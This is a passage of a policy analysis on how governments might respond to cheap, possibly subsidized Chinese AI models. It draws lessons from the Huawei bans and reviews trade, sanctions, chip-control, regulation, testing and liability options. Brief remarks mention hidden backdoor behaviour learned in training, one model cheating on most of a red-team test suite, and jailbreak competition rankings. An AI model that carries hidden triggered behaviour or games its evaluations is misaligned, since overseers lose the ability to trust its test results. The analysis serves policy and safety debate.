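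An earlier case ended similarly. Yap reports that in 2010 the Commission found that Chinese exporters of modems, including Huawei, had benefited from subsidies, which Huawei denied. The Commission cut the investigation short after the complainant reached a "cooperation agreement" with Huawei. A government that relies on injured companies to complain may wait a long time if those companies also want to do business with the subsidized rival or its government.

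### American and British bans

The United States acted on security grounds instead. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in 2019 the Commerce Department required American companies to obtain a licence before supplying Huawei. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on either company's products, and in 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from them.

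In January 2020 Britain excluded Huawei from the most sensitive parts of its networks and capped its share elsewhere at 35 per cent. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could not vouch for equipment with substitute chips, and in July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year. Operators must remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. American sanctions therefore contributed more to the ban than the faults found in Banbury, which officials had known about for years.

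Britain also passed a law in 2021 that imposes security duties on all operators, whichever supplier they use. The review had noted that the maximum fine for poor security was £2 million. An operator facing a £10 million repair could save money by paying the fine instead. The new law strengthens the incentive to make repairs by allowing fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, or £500 million for an operator with sales of £5 billion. The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council's *Advisory Council Independent Report* calls the law a heavy burden on operators but important for security. It also warns that Britain still relies on a small number of suppliers, which makes its networks more vulnerable to disruption and attack. Excluding Huawei removed one risky supplier but left operators with fewer alternatives to Ericsson and Nokia.

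### The American removal programme

In 2020, Congress ordered the FCC to pay small carriers to remove and replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. It provided $1.9 billion, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC could offer only about 39.5 per cent of that amount. PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear* reports that one rural carrier, Viaero Wireless, told the FCC it could not finish the work with 40 per cent of the money.

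In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Carriers began to receive the extra money in May 2025, and most then had a year to finish removing the equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June 2026, carriers had certified removal for only 53 of 126 applications. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 per cent of the total estimate. It repaid the loan in June 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

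By then, money was no longer the main obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that half of the 26 carriers given more time in May blamed supply problems, seven were waiting for permits, and three had lost time to bad weather. The FCC (2026) describes a later request for more time to work on five towers in northern Wisconsin. The towers' owner allows only crews it has certified, few of them work in the area, and the one booked for the job had withdrawn.

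### Whether AI models repeat this history

The House committees argue that Chinese AI models are following the same path. According to Smalley, they warn that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. How well the comparison works depends on where the model runs.

| | Huawei equipment | Open-weight model on a server the user chooses | Model on the Chinese developer's servers |
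|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's access after the sale | Often remote access for maintenance | None, unless the user grants it | Sees requests and can change the model |
| If the supplier withdraws | Repairs and updates stop | The existing copy keeps working | The service stops |
| Replacement | Crews visit each site | Engineers change and retest software | Engineers change and retest software |
| Finding it | Visible hardware | Can sit unnamed inside another product | Can sit unnamed inside another product |

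**Remote access.** British officials rated the risk from suppliers' administrative access to networks high, because someone with such access could shut down equipment or copy data on a large scale. They rated the risk of a hidden backdoor in the equipment only moderate, partly because attackers had easier methods. A company that runs downloaded AI model weights on its own servers avoids the risk from supplier access. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb does this through an American provider, using adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

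The second risk remains, and may be harder to manage than it was with Huawei. The Banbury inspectors could read Huawei's source code but struggled to confirm that it matched the product. Users of open-weight models can check that they have the file the developer published, but nobody can rule out a hidden behaviour by reading trillions of numbers. A harmful instruction learned in training could also do more damage in an AI agent that can send emails or change files than in a model that only summarizes documents.

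**Replacement.** The committees' own evidence suggests that most models are much easier to replace than a radio mast. DoorDash told them that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could move most other uses almost immediately. If each of the hardest cases needed six engineers for half a year, at $250,000 per engineer per year, each replacement would cost $750,000. The roughly $5 billion for the telecoms programme would pay for more than 6,600 of them. The bill could get that large if Chinese models spread through thousands of complex systems, but it is unclear why taxpayers should pay it. Congress paid for small carriers that could not afford the work themselves, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash can afford it.

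**Lock-in.** New telecoms equipment often had to work with the old. The first 5G networks relied on existing 4G equipment, so British operators tended to stay with the same supplier. A company that switches to another developer's AI model has to rewrite instructions, repeat any extra training and test the results, but it also has to do some of this for each new version from the same developer.

Dependence could still grow. The committees point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies could usually keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but they would miss later improvements and security fixes. The cost of switching would depend on the alternatives. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight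 model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Chinese AI models could be harder to trace than Huawei equipment. Carriers could list the Huawei equipment on their towers, but a company may not know that its software uses a Chinese model if its supplier adapted a model from another supplier. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over a year, but one download can serve millions of people or none, so the figure is a poor guide to how many systems would need attention.

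## Measures that restrict or penalize subsidized models

Britain and the United States acted against Huawei on security grounds, while Europe's subsidy case achieved little. American policy on Chinese AI is developing similarly. Officials complain about subsidies and copied technology, but the American measures in force by early December 2026 are based on national security. They would apply equally to a Chinese developer that had never received state money.

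### Why import duties barely reach AI models

Countries usually respond to a foreign subsidy with a countervailing duty, but the WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods, and American law applies countervailing and anti-dumping duties only to imported merchandise. In a 2009 case about enriched uranium, the US Supreme Court accepted that services fall outside the anti-dumping law, though it let officials treat uranium supplied under an enrichment contract as a good. That uranium was physically imported, unlike an answer from DeepSeek's servers.

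The WTO's services agreement has no equivalent rules. It commits members to negotiate about subsidies, but after three decades they have not agreed on anything binding. A country that thinks a foreign subsidy is hurting its service companies can ask for consultations, and the other government must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

American courts might not treat a downloaded file of model weights as a product, even though it looks more like one. The US International Trade Commission can block imported "articles" that infringe patents. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a company that planned dental aligners in Pakistan and sent the digital files to Texas for printing, and it held that the files were not articles. Import duties fall under separate law, but similar reasoning could exempt model weights from them.

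A duty would achieve little even if it applied. Duties are usually a percentage of the price, so free weights would still be free. On DeepSeek's hosted service, a duty at Trina Solar's rate of 23.75 per cent would raise the peak price of V4-Pro from $3.96 to $4.90, still far below the $40 that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers could also avoid the duty by buying the same model from an American host.

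WTO members had also promised since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software. This moratorium expired on 30 March 2026. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first lapse, but the industry association CCIA (2026) points out that the moratorium also lapsed in 1999, after failed talks in Seattle. The WTO's General Council met for two days in October without deciding anything about the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

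Few countries seem likely to use their new freedom to impose digital tariffs. PwC (2026) reports that 66 WTO members, with about 70 per cent of world trade, are going ahead with a separate agreement that rules them out. VATupdate's *WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) predicts that many members will leave things as they are for now, because the tariffs are technically and legally hard to impose. The United States, the country most worried about Chinese models, wanted to extend the moratorium because its technology companies could lose a great deal from digital tariffs. But it objects to how the separate agreement is being brought into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) reports that American diplomats criticized the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of the agreement, while the EU defended her.

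Section 301 is the American law best suited to penalizing subsidized models, and the government used it for its 2026 case on excess capacity. It allows fees or restrictions on a country's services as well as duties on its goods. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has said he is taking "a very close look" at how China spreads its AI, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, but that is still some way from opening a case. A fee on Chinese AI services would do little for safety if customers moved to American hosts of the same Chinese models. The hosts would gain revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have no more money for safety work than before.

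### What the EU can do about subsidized services

The EU can act against subsidized services under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023. The regulation covers any company doing business in the EU, and its definition of a subsidy includes government purchases of services, which the WTO definition leaves out. Companies must report foreign support before large takeovers and public tenders. The European Commission can also open an investigation on its own initiative in any other market, including AI models. The best-known cases under the regulation concern trains, wind turbines and security scanners.

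The Commission would have to show that a developer received a subsidy and that the subsidy distorted competition in Europe. The public evidence of large subsidies to DeepSeek or Moonshot is too weak to show this, but an investigation could strengthen it. Officials can demand documents, and if a company refuses to cooperate, they can decide the case on the facts they have. A request for DeepSeek's loan terms and the prices it pays for Chinese chips would be useful even if it never led to a penalty.

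Small subsidies would probably not trigger action under the regulation, which treats support of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to distort the market. A developer that received Shenzhen's maximum computing voucher of 10 million yuan three years in a row would receive about that much.

Some of the remedies suit open-weight developers poorly. The Commission can accept a promise to publish research results or to license technology on fair terms, but DeepSeek already gives its weights away. A company can also offer to repay the subsidy, but the government that granted it might return the money another way. A more useful precedent is the 2024 takeover of most of PPF Telecom by the Emirati telecoms company e&, which the Commission allowed after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. Removing such a guarantee from an AI developer could directly improve safety, but neither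 DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have one.

The Commission may also weigh a subsidy's benefits for wider EU policy against the harm to competition. It could therefore treat a grant for safety testing more leniently than one that pays for discounts, whereas a countervailing duty does not depend on what the grant is for.

### Threats of sanctions over distillation

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration's main complaint about Chinese developers was alleged theft rather than subsidies. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Michael Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper models, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that committed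 theft.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a named company, so a listing mainly makes it harder for an AI developer to buy American chips and software. It does not seem to cut off American access to the developer's models, although Axios expects it to. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Just Security notes that two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models.

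Financial sanctions would reach further because they forbid Americans to do any business with a company. Their effect on the use of a model would depend partly on its licence. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue of more than $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Moonshot were under sanctions, an American company in that position could not lawfully sign one. Sanctions would have less effect on the many other open-weight models whose permissive licences require no agreement with the developer.

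Sanctions might also face a challenge in court. The emergency law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights qualify.

The government has since strengthened its accusation. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". At Claude Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would have cost $50,000. The lost fees are small, so the damage depends on how much research the copying saved the companies.

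The administration has not carried out its threats. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported on 20 November that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That week President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoke warmly of China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

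If penalties did deter distillation, they could make safeguards more valuable by keeping followers further behind. In the earlier example, a closed developer's safeguards stopped 64 attacks in the first year when a free model with similar abilities arrived after five months. If that model arrived after eight months, the safeguards would stop 88 attacks, 10 a month for the first eight months and 2 a month for the remaining four. But the penalties give Chinese developers no reason to strengthen their own safeguards, since a company that copied would face the same sanctions however strong its safeguards were.

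### Bans on government use

The clearest American restriction is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before publication.

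Its legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. A council of agencies reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS can then exclude the supplier from civilian agencies, the Defense Department can exclude it from military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence can exclude it from intelligence agencies. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors may not supply an excluded product to the government or use it in performing the contract. The first such order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, so the law is not limited to Chinese suppliers.

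DHS banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies on security grounds and made no claim about subsidies. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes its main concern, that requests sent to DeepSeek may carry sensitive data to China. An agency that runs the weights on its own servers avoids this problem, but DHS also says that the models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws. The order describes DeepSeek as privately owned, and the ban would still apply if its state investors sold their shares.

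The ban is also narrow. According to AsiaOne, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The No Adversarial AI Act would exclude all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems, but Congress had not passed it when the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) appeared in October. Several states acted much earlier. In February 2025, Virginia became the third to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

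Procurement bans probably have little effect on American developers' revenue, because federal agencies are not known to have been major customers of DeepSeek. The side effects are also small, apart from what contractors must spend to find out which models their software contains.

### Restricting private companies

The Commerce Department could go much further by using its powers over foreign information technology to forbid American companies to host a particular developer's models or send requests to servers in China. Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted the software and hardware that connect cars to the internet when they came from any company subject to Chinese or Russian control.

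Such a rule would reach cloud companies, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints once the weights are public. A cloud company that hosts the model commercially is one such chokepoint.

Just Security recommends testing Chinese models first, publishing the results and using them to decide which models and uses to restrict. It estimates that a robust testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year. That seems worth paying to avoid a ban based on nationality, which would cover a small translation model as readily as one that can write cyberattacks.

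The House committees' report of November 2026 also does not recommend a general ban. According to Smalley, its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They ask the government to subsidize American open-weight developers by giving them access to federal computing. In Jensen and colleagues' model, responding to one subsidy with another can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

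The administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that officials hope to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, but it is unclear whether the idea has much support. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency that broke the story, uses Alibaba's Qwen and says it substantially retrained the model.

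Disclosure would be cheap and would help companies trace which models they are running. But a model's nationality is a poor guide to its safety. A company would have to disclose that it uses Qwen, even if it had carefully retrained the model, but not that it uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in most of Gray Swan's tests. According to Just Security, such labels would be meaningless without public test results.

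Stronger measures would meet heavy opposition. Nearly 200 start-ups have asked the administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle, quoted in an article from the think tank CEPA, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" if they were cut off.

That is probably an exaggeration, because cheap American models exist. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a year on output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the peak price. The same number of tokens would cost about $126,000 from GPT-6 Luna and about $5 million from Gemini 4 Carbon. A ban would therefore most hurt companies that need a better model than Luna but can't afford the best American ones.

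### How China has responded

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in July as "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said many American companies distil Chinese models. If so, a strict rule against distillation could also penalize some American developers.

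China has so far responded only verbally, but it has stronger options. In 2025 it answered American tariffs partly by requiring export licences for rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need. It could also restrict foreign access to its best models, and the House committees say it has considered doing so. That would reduce the pressure on American developers more than most American measures would, at no cost to the US government, but American users would lose the cheap models.

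Restrictions could also split the market into countries that use American models and countries that use Chinese ones. American policy has already given foreign customers a reason to prefer models they can download. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government later backed down, but foreign companies that depended on Fable had already suddenly lost access to it.

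### Chip controls

Limits on chips are the strongest American measure because they affect a model before anyone can download it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have responded partly by renting computers in other countries.

A rule announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licences. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources,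 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Slower Chinese releases or less distillation would keep the safeguards on closed models valuable for longer. Scarce chips also raise the price of hosted Chinese models, which eases the pressure on rivals' revenue. But the leading American developers would still be racing one another.

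But the controls also reward efficiency. Suppose they halve the number of chips a Chinese developer can use, and it responds by inventing a method that needs 40 per cent less computing per token. It can then serve 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83 per cent as many tokens as before. If it publishes the method, an American rival with all its chips can serve 67 per cent more. The controls still hold the Chinese developer back relative to its rivals, but AI becomes cheaper for everyone, including attackers who run their own copies.

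If chip scarcity encourages developers to publish their weights, export controls may move users from hosted services to copies that nobody can monitor. The controls also give Beijing a stronger reason to subsidize Chinese chips.

### China's own rules against price wars

The Chinese government has its own reasons to dislike price wars, which it calls "involution", meaning competition that demands ever more effort and leaves nobody better off. According to Zhang and Song, three food-delivery platforms spent more than 100 billion yuan competing with one another in two quarters of 2025. A revised competition law that took effect in October 2025 forbids platforms to force merchants to sell below cost. This provision would rarely apply to AI models, because a developer that cuts its own token price isn't forcing anyone else to sell below cost.

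China's older Price Law fits better, because it prohibits selling below cost to drive out competitors. Whether a price is below cost depends on which costs regulators count. Under guidelines for carmakers from February 2026, these include manufacturing, administrative, financial and selling costs. MiniMax would fail a similar test even if regulators ignored its research costs, because its direct and selling costs exceeded its revenue by about 5 per cent in the first half of 2026. If they included research, its prices would have to be at least 3.6 times as high to cover its costs at the same volume. Regulators would still have to show that MiniMax intended to drive out competitors.

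There is no sign that Chinese regulators have applied these rules to AI. MLex's *China distinguishes legitimate discounting from 'malicious' low-price conduct* (2026) lists the campaign's priorities as livestream shopping, food delivery and key industrial products. According to a commentary in a publication linked to the regulator, the campaign targets cheap, poor-quality goods rather than low prices as such.

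If Beijing enforced a minimum price for AI, it would help the Chinese developers with the thinnest margins, whose safety budgets are probably most at risk. But Zhang and Song warn that such policies encourage companies to collude, and that a company can also satisfy a cost rule by cutting its investment in innovation. A developer could cut safety work for the same reason. If its full cost is $2 per million tokens and 5 cents of that pays for safety work, dropping the work would lower its legal minimum price to $1.95 and let it undercut a developer that kept doing the work.

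### Whether protected profits would pay for safety

Most of these measures could leave American developers with more revenue, but none requires them to spend it on safety. Suppose a ban on hosting Chinese models brings an American developer an extra $1 billion in gross profit. If it puts 5 per cent of its budget into safety, as in the earlier example, safety work gains $50 million, and much of the other $950 million may go to faster development. Customers have then paid $20 for each extra dollar of safety work. A developer that feared bankruptcy might spend the money more cautiously, but the companies that would gain most, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are not the closest to bankruptcy.

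Restricting or penalizing subsidized models could either weaken or strengthen the motive to race. If cheap models hurt the runner-up more than the leader, removing them would narrow the difference between first and second place, and both companies would have less reason to rush. But if cheap models had made the lead nearly worthless, removing them would restore a reason to race.

Protecting developers from subsidized rivals also reduces the pressure on them to become more efficient. OpenAI cut its serving costs while cheap rivals were taking customers, and it might have tried less hard to do so without that competition. Slower progress could improve safety if it applied to dangerous capabilities, but protection might slow only efforts to cut costs.

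A ban would also leave independent safety researchers with fewer open-weight models to study. They can examine the inside of these models, alter them and repeat one another's experiments, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. American open-weight models would remain available, but they are fewer and mostly weaker. A ban could exempt research, but small groups that rent computers would still need a host willing to offer the model.

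The measures also differ in what they encourage Chinese developers to do.

| Measure | Would giving up state money help the developer escape it? | Would stronger safeguards help? |
|---|---|---|
| Countervailing duty | Yes | No |
| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Yes | Possibly, if the subsidy paid for them |
| Sanctions over distillation | No | No |
| Federal ban on DeepSeek | No | Not clearly |
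| Ban on all Chinese models | No | No |
| Restrictions based on safety tests | No | Yes |
| Chip controls | No | No |
| Chinese minimum-price rule | No | No, because they raise costs |

Restrictions based on safety tests are the only measure here that clearly rewards a Chinese developer for making its model safer. They would be fairer and more useful if American models had to pass the same tests. CEPA notes that the US government's voluntary framework for checking models before release applies only to closed models, so the government asks more of OpenAI and Anthropic than of developers who publish their weights.

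## Measures that pay for safety work or require it of everyone

A government worried that developers will neglect safety can require safety work or pay for it without intervening in prices. It then doesn't have to determine whether DeepSeek's loans were cheap or whether Moonshot sells below cost. Suppose a law makes every developer spend 5 cents per million tokens on safety. A developer under price pressure could still cut its marketing, but spending less than that on safety would break the law. If the law doesn't reach low-cost developers, though, it increases their cost advantage by 5 cents per million tokens.

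### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act reaches further than any American law. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, at its recent pace of sales, and €15 million for MiniMax, which is about 7 per cent of its revenue.

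Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Developers of models without systemic risk can skip much of the documentation and need no representative in the EU if they use a free and open licence. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify for these exemptions, because its licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The main gap for cheap models is the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb is:

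training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

K3 uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 could be above or below the threshold despite its 2.8 trillion total parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion parameters per token, would need about 93 trillion tokens. Later training by trial and error also counts and could push either model over the threshold. An efficient design therefore lowers a developer's legal burden as well as its costs. The Commission can still apply the rules to a model below the threshold by designating it, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

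Chinese developers have shown little sign of trying to comply. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories, but no Chinese developer was, and Meta refused. Early in 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority responded by restricting the service. That dispute concerned privacy, but a developer could give the Commission the same answer about safety tests.

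If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, the Commission's guidelines make the company that builds the model into a European product responsible for it instead. A European company that only retrains a model usually doesn't take over the developer's duties unless, as a rough guide, the retraining takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

### The American state laws

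California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. The New York and Illinois details below come from The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
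| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

These laws probably don't cover most cheap Chinese models. California's applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. New York uses the same revenue threshold. Z.ai and MiniMax are on course to stay well below it in 2026. Alibaba earns far more, but it would be covered only if it also trained a large enough model. K3 would have needed about 333 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly nine times the number Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models.

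The extra cost to American developers is small. If the state laws cost Anthropic $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, or about 3 cents on the $40 price of a million Fable tokens. The penalties are small too. California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Developers could therefore find it cheaper to pay a fine than to fix the problem, as British telecoms operators once could.

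Delaying a release can cost a developer more than compliance paperwork does. CEPA describes a voluntary federal framework under which developers of closed models give the US government access 30 days before release. If a new flagship model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $800 million in sales, unless the developer needed the time for its own tests anyway. Developers who publish their weights are exempt from this delay. If either group is exempt, it should be the developers of closed models, because they can still correct a model after release.

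A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set threshold on tests of dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 would be a clear candidate, since it built working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. The tests would have to take place before a model is published. A developer in Beijing could ignore the law, so the law would also have to bar cloud companies from hosting untested models. That would protect ordinary customers but not the victims of attackers who run their own copies.

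### Paying for safety research

A government grant to a developer may pay for safety work it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $600 million a year on safety and then receives a $100 million safety grant. If its total safety spending stays at $600 million, the grant has freed $100 million for faster development. Grants to universities and independent institutes avoid this problem, and anyone can use the results, including Chinese developers.

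Existing programmes are tiny compared with the industry. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with £15 million to fund outside research on controlling AI. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds that amount every three hours. California's SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funds it.

More money for safety has diminishing returns in Gan's model. A developer that raises safety's share of its computing from 5 to 25 per cent gains safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. Requiring every developer to do this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, a large improvement but much smaller than a common limit on speed would bring.

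Better safety research may also encourage developers to go faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. In Jensen and colleagues' formula for spending on performance, suppose that θ = 1.5, that a disaster causes a loss equal to half the value of the prize, and that new research halves each of two developers' chances of causing a disaster, from 10 to 5 per cent. Each developer's best spending on performance then nearly doubles. Total risk still falls by about half in this example, so the research is worth having, but the risk would fall further without the extra spending.

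### Testing at public expense

Public testing has a stronger case than most of these measures. If a thorough test of one model costs $2 million and 20 companies host the model, separate tests would cost $40 million, and each company would be tempted to rely on the others. Microsoft already leaves testing to its customers for models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones. Its documentation, quoted in Just Security, states that these models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

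Governments can quickly test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, CAISI and Britain's institute published their joint findings on K3 within days. Ten governments, including those of the United States and Britain, already share testing methods through an international network. Joint reports would make it harder for China to dismiss the results as protectionism.

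Test results only help if someone acts on them, and buyers can do so by requiring suppliers to meet a testing standard. The US standards agency NIST cannot make its standards binding, but its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as voluntary advice and is now a condition in defence contracts. A testing standard for AI models could spread in the same way, first among large companies and then through federal purchasing. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to strengthen their safeguards, at least in models they want American companies to use.

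### When a counter-subsidy helps

The House committees want to subsidize American open-weight developers with federal computing, and CEPA reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is considering ways to encourage more American open releases. Whether these efforts would make users safer depends on which models users switch from.

In the earlier example, the closed model complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests and the cheap one with 20 per cent. When the cheap model had 40 per cent of the market, 9.2 per cent of all harmful requests succeeded. Suppose a subsidized American open-weight model complies with 8 per cent and takes a fifth of the market.

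| Where its users come from | Closed | American open | Cheap foreign | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap foreign model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 6.8% |
| The closed model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 10.4% |

The subsidy backfires in the second case, even though the new model is safer than the foreign one. The assumption that an American model would have better safeguards could also be wrong, since Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's competition.

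The subsidy would add another competitor if it paid for a new developer to train models at the frontier. Paying for stronger safeguards on an existing American model, or for a model no more capable than those anyone can already download, would be much safer. A government could write that capability limit into the grant and require independent tests before the developer publishes the weights. The limit would rise as Chinese models improved, so the subsidized model could keep up with them but not surpass them.

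### Liability when someone else hosts the model

When a cheap model causes harm, the developer, the host, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user may all be involved. The developer is best placed to prevent the harm but is often the hardest to sue. A victim could sue Moonshot in California and win, then find that the company has few assets there to pay the judgment.

The EU's revised product liability rules partly solve this. They cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. A company that builds a free model into a paid product can be liable for the model's defects. However, the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and courts will have to decide whether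 this exclusion covers weights that a company publishes to attract customers. The rules compensate people only for injuries, damage to property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover a bank that loses money in a cyberattack.

Liability has less effect on developers with little money. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion of harm. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a developer with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million, and it skips the precaution. A developer weakened by a price war has even less to lose. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full $10 billion would charge much more to cover a developer that skipped the precaution.

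Companies that host models are easier to reach and can add filters, so it makes sense to hold them liable for some harm. Liability would lead them to charge more or drop risky models, and some customers would then download the weights and run them without filters. Limiting liability to harm that reasonable filtering would have prevented gives hosts a reason to filter without making them pay for all the harm a model causes.

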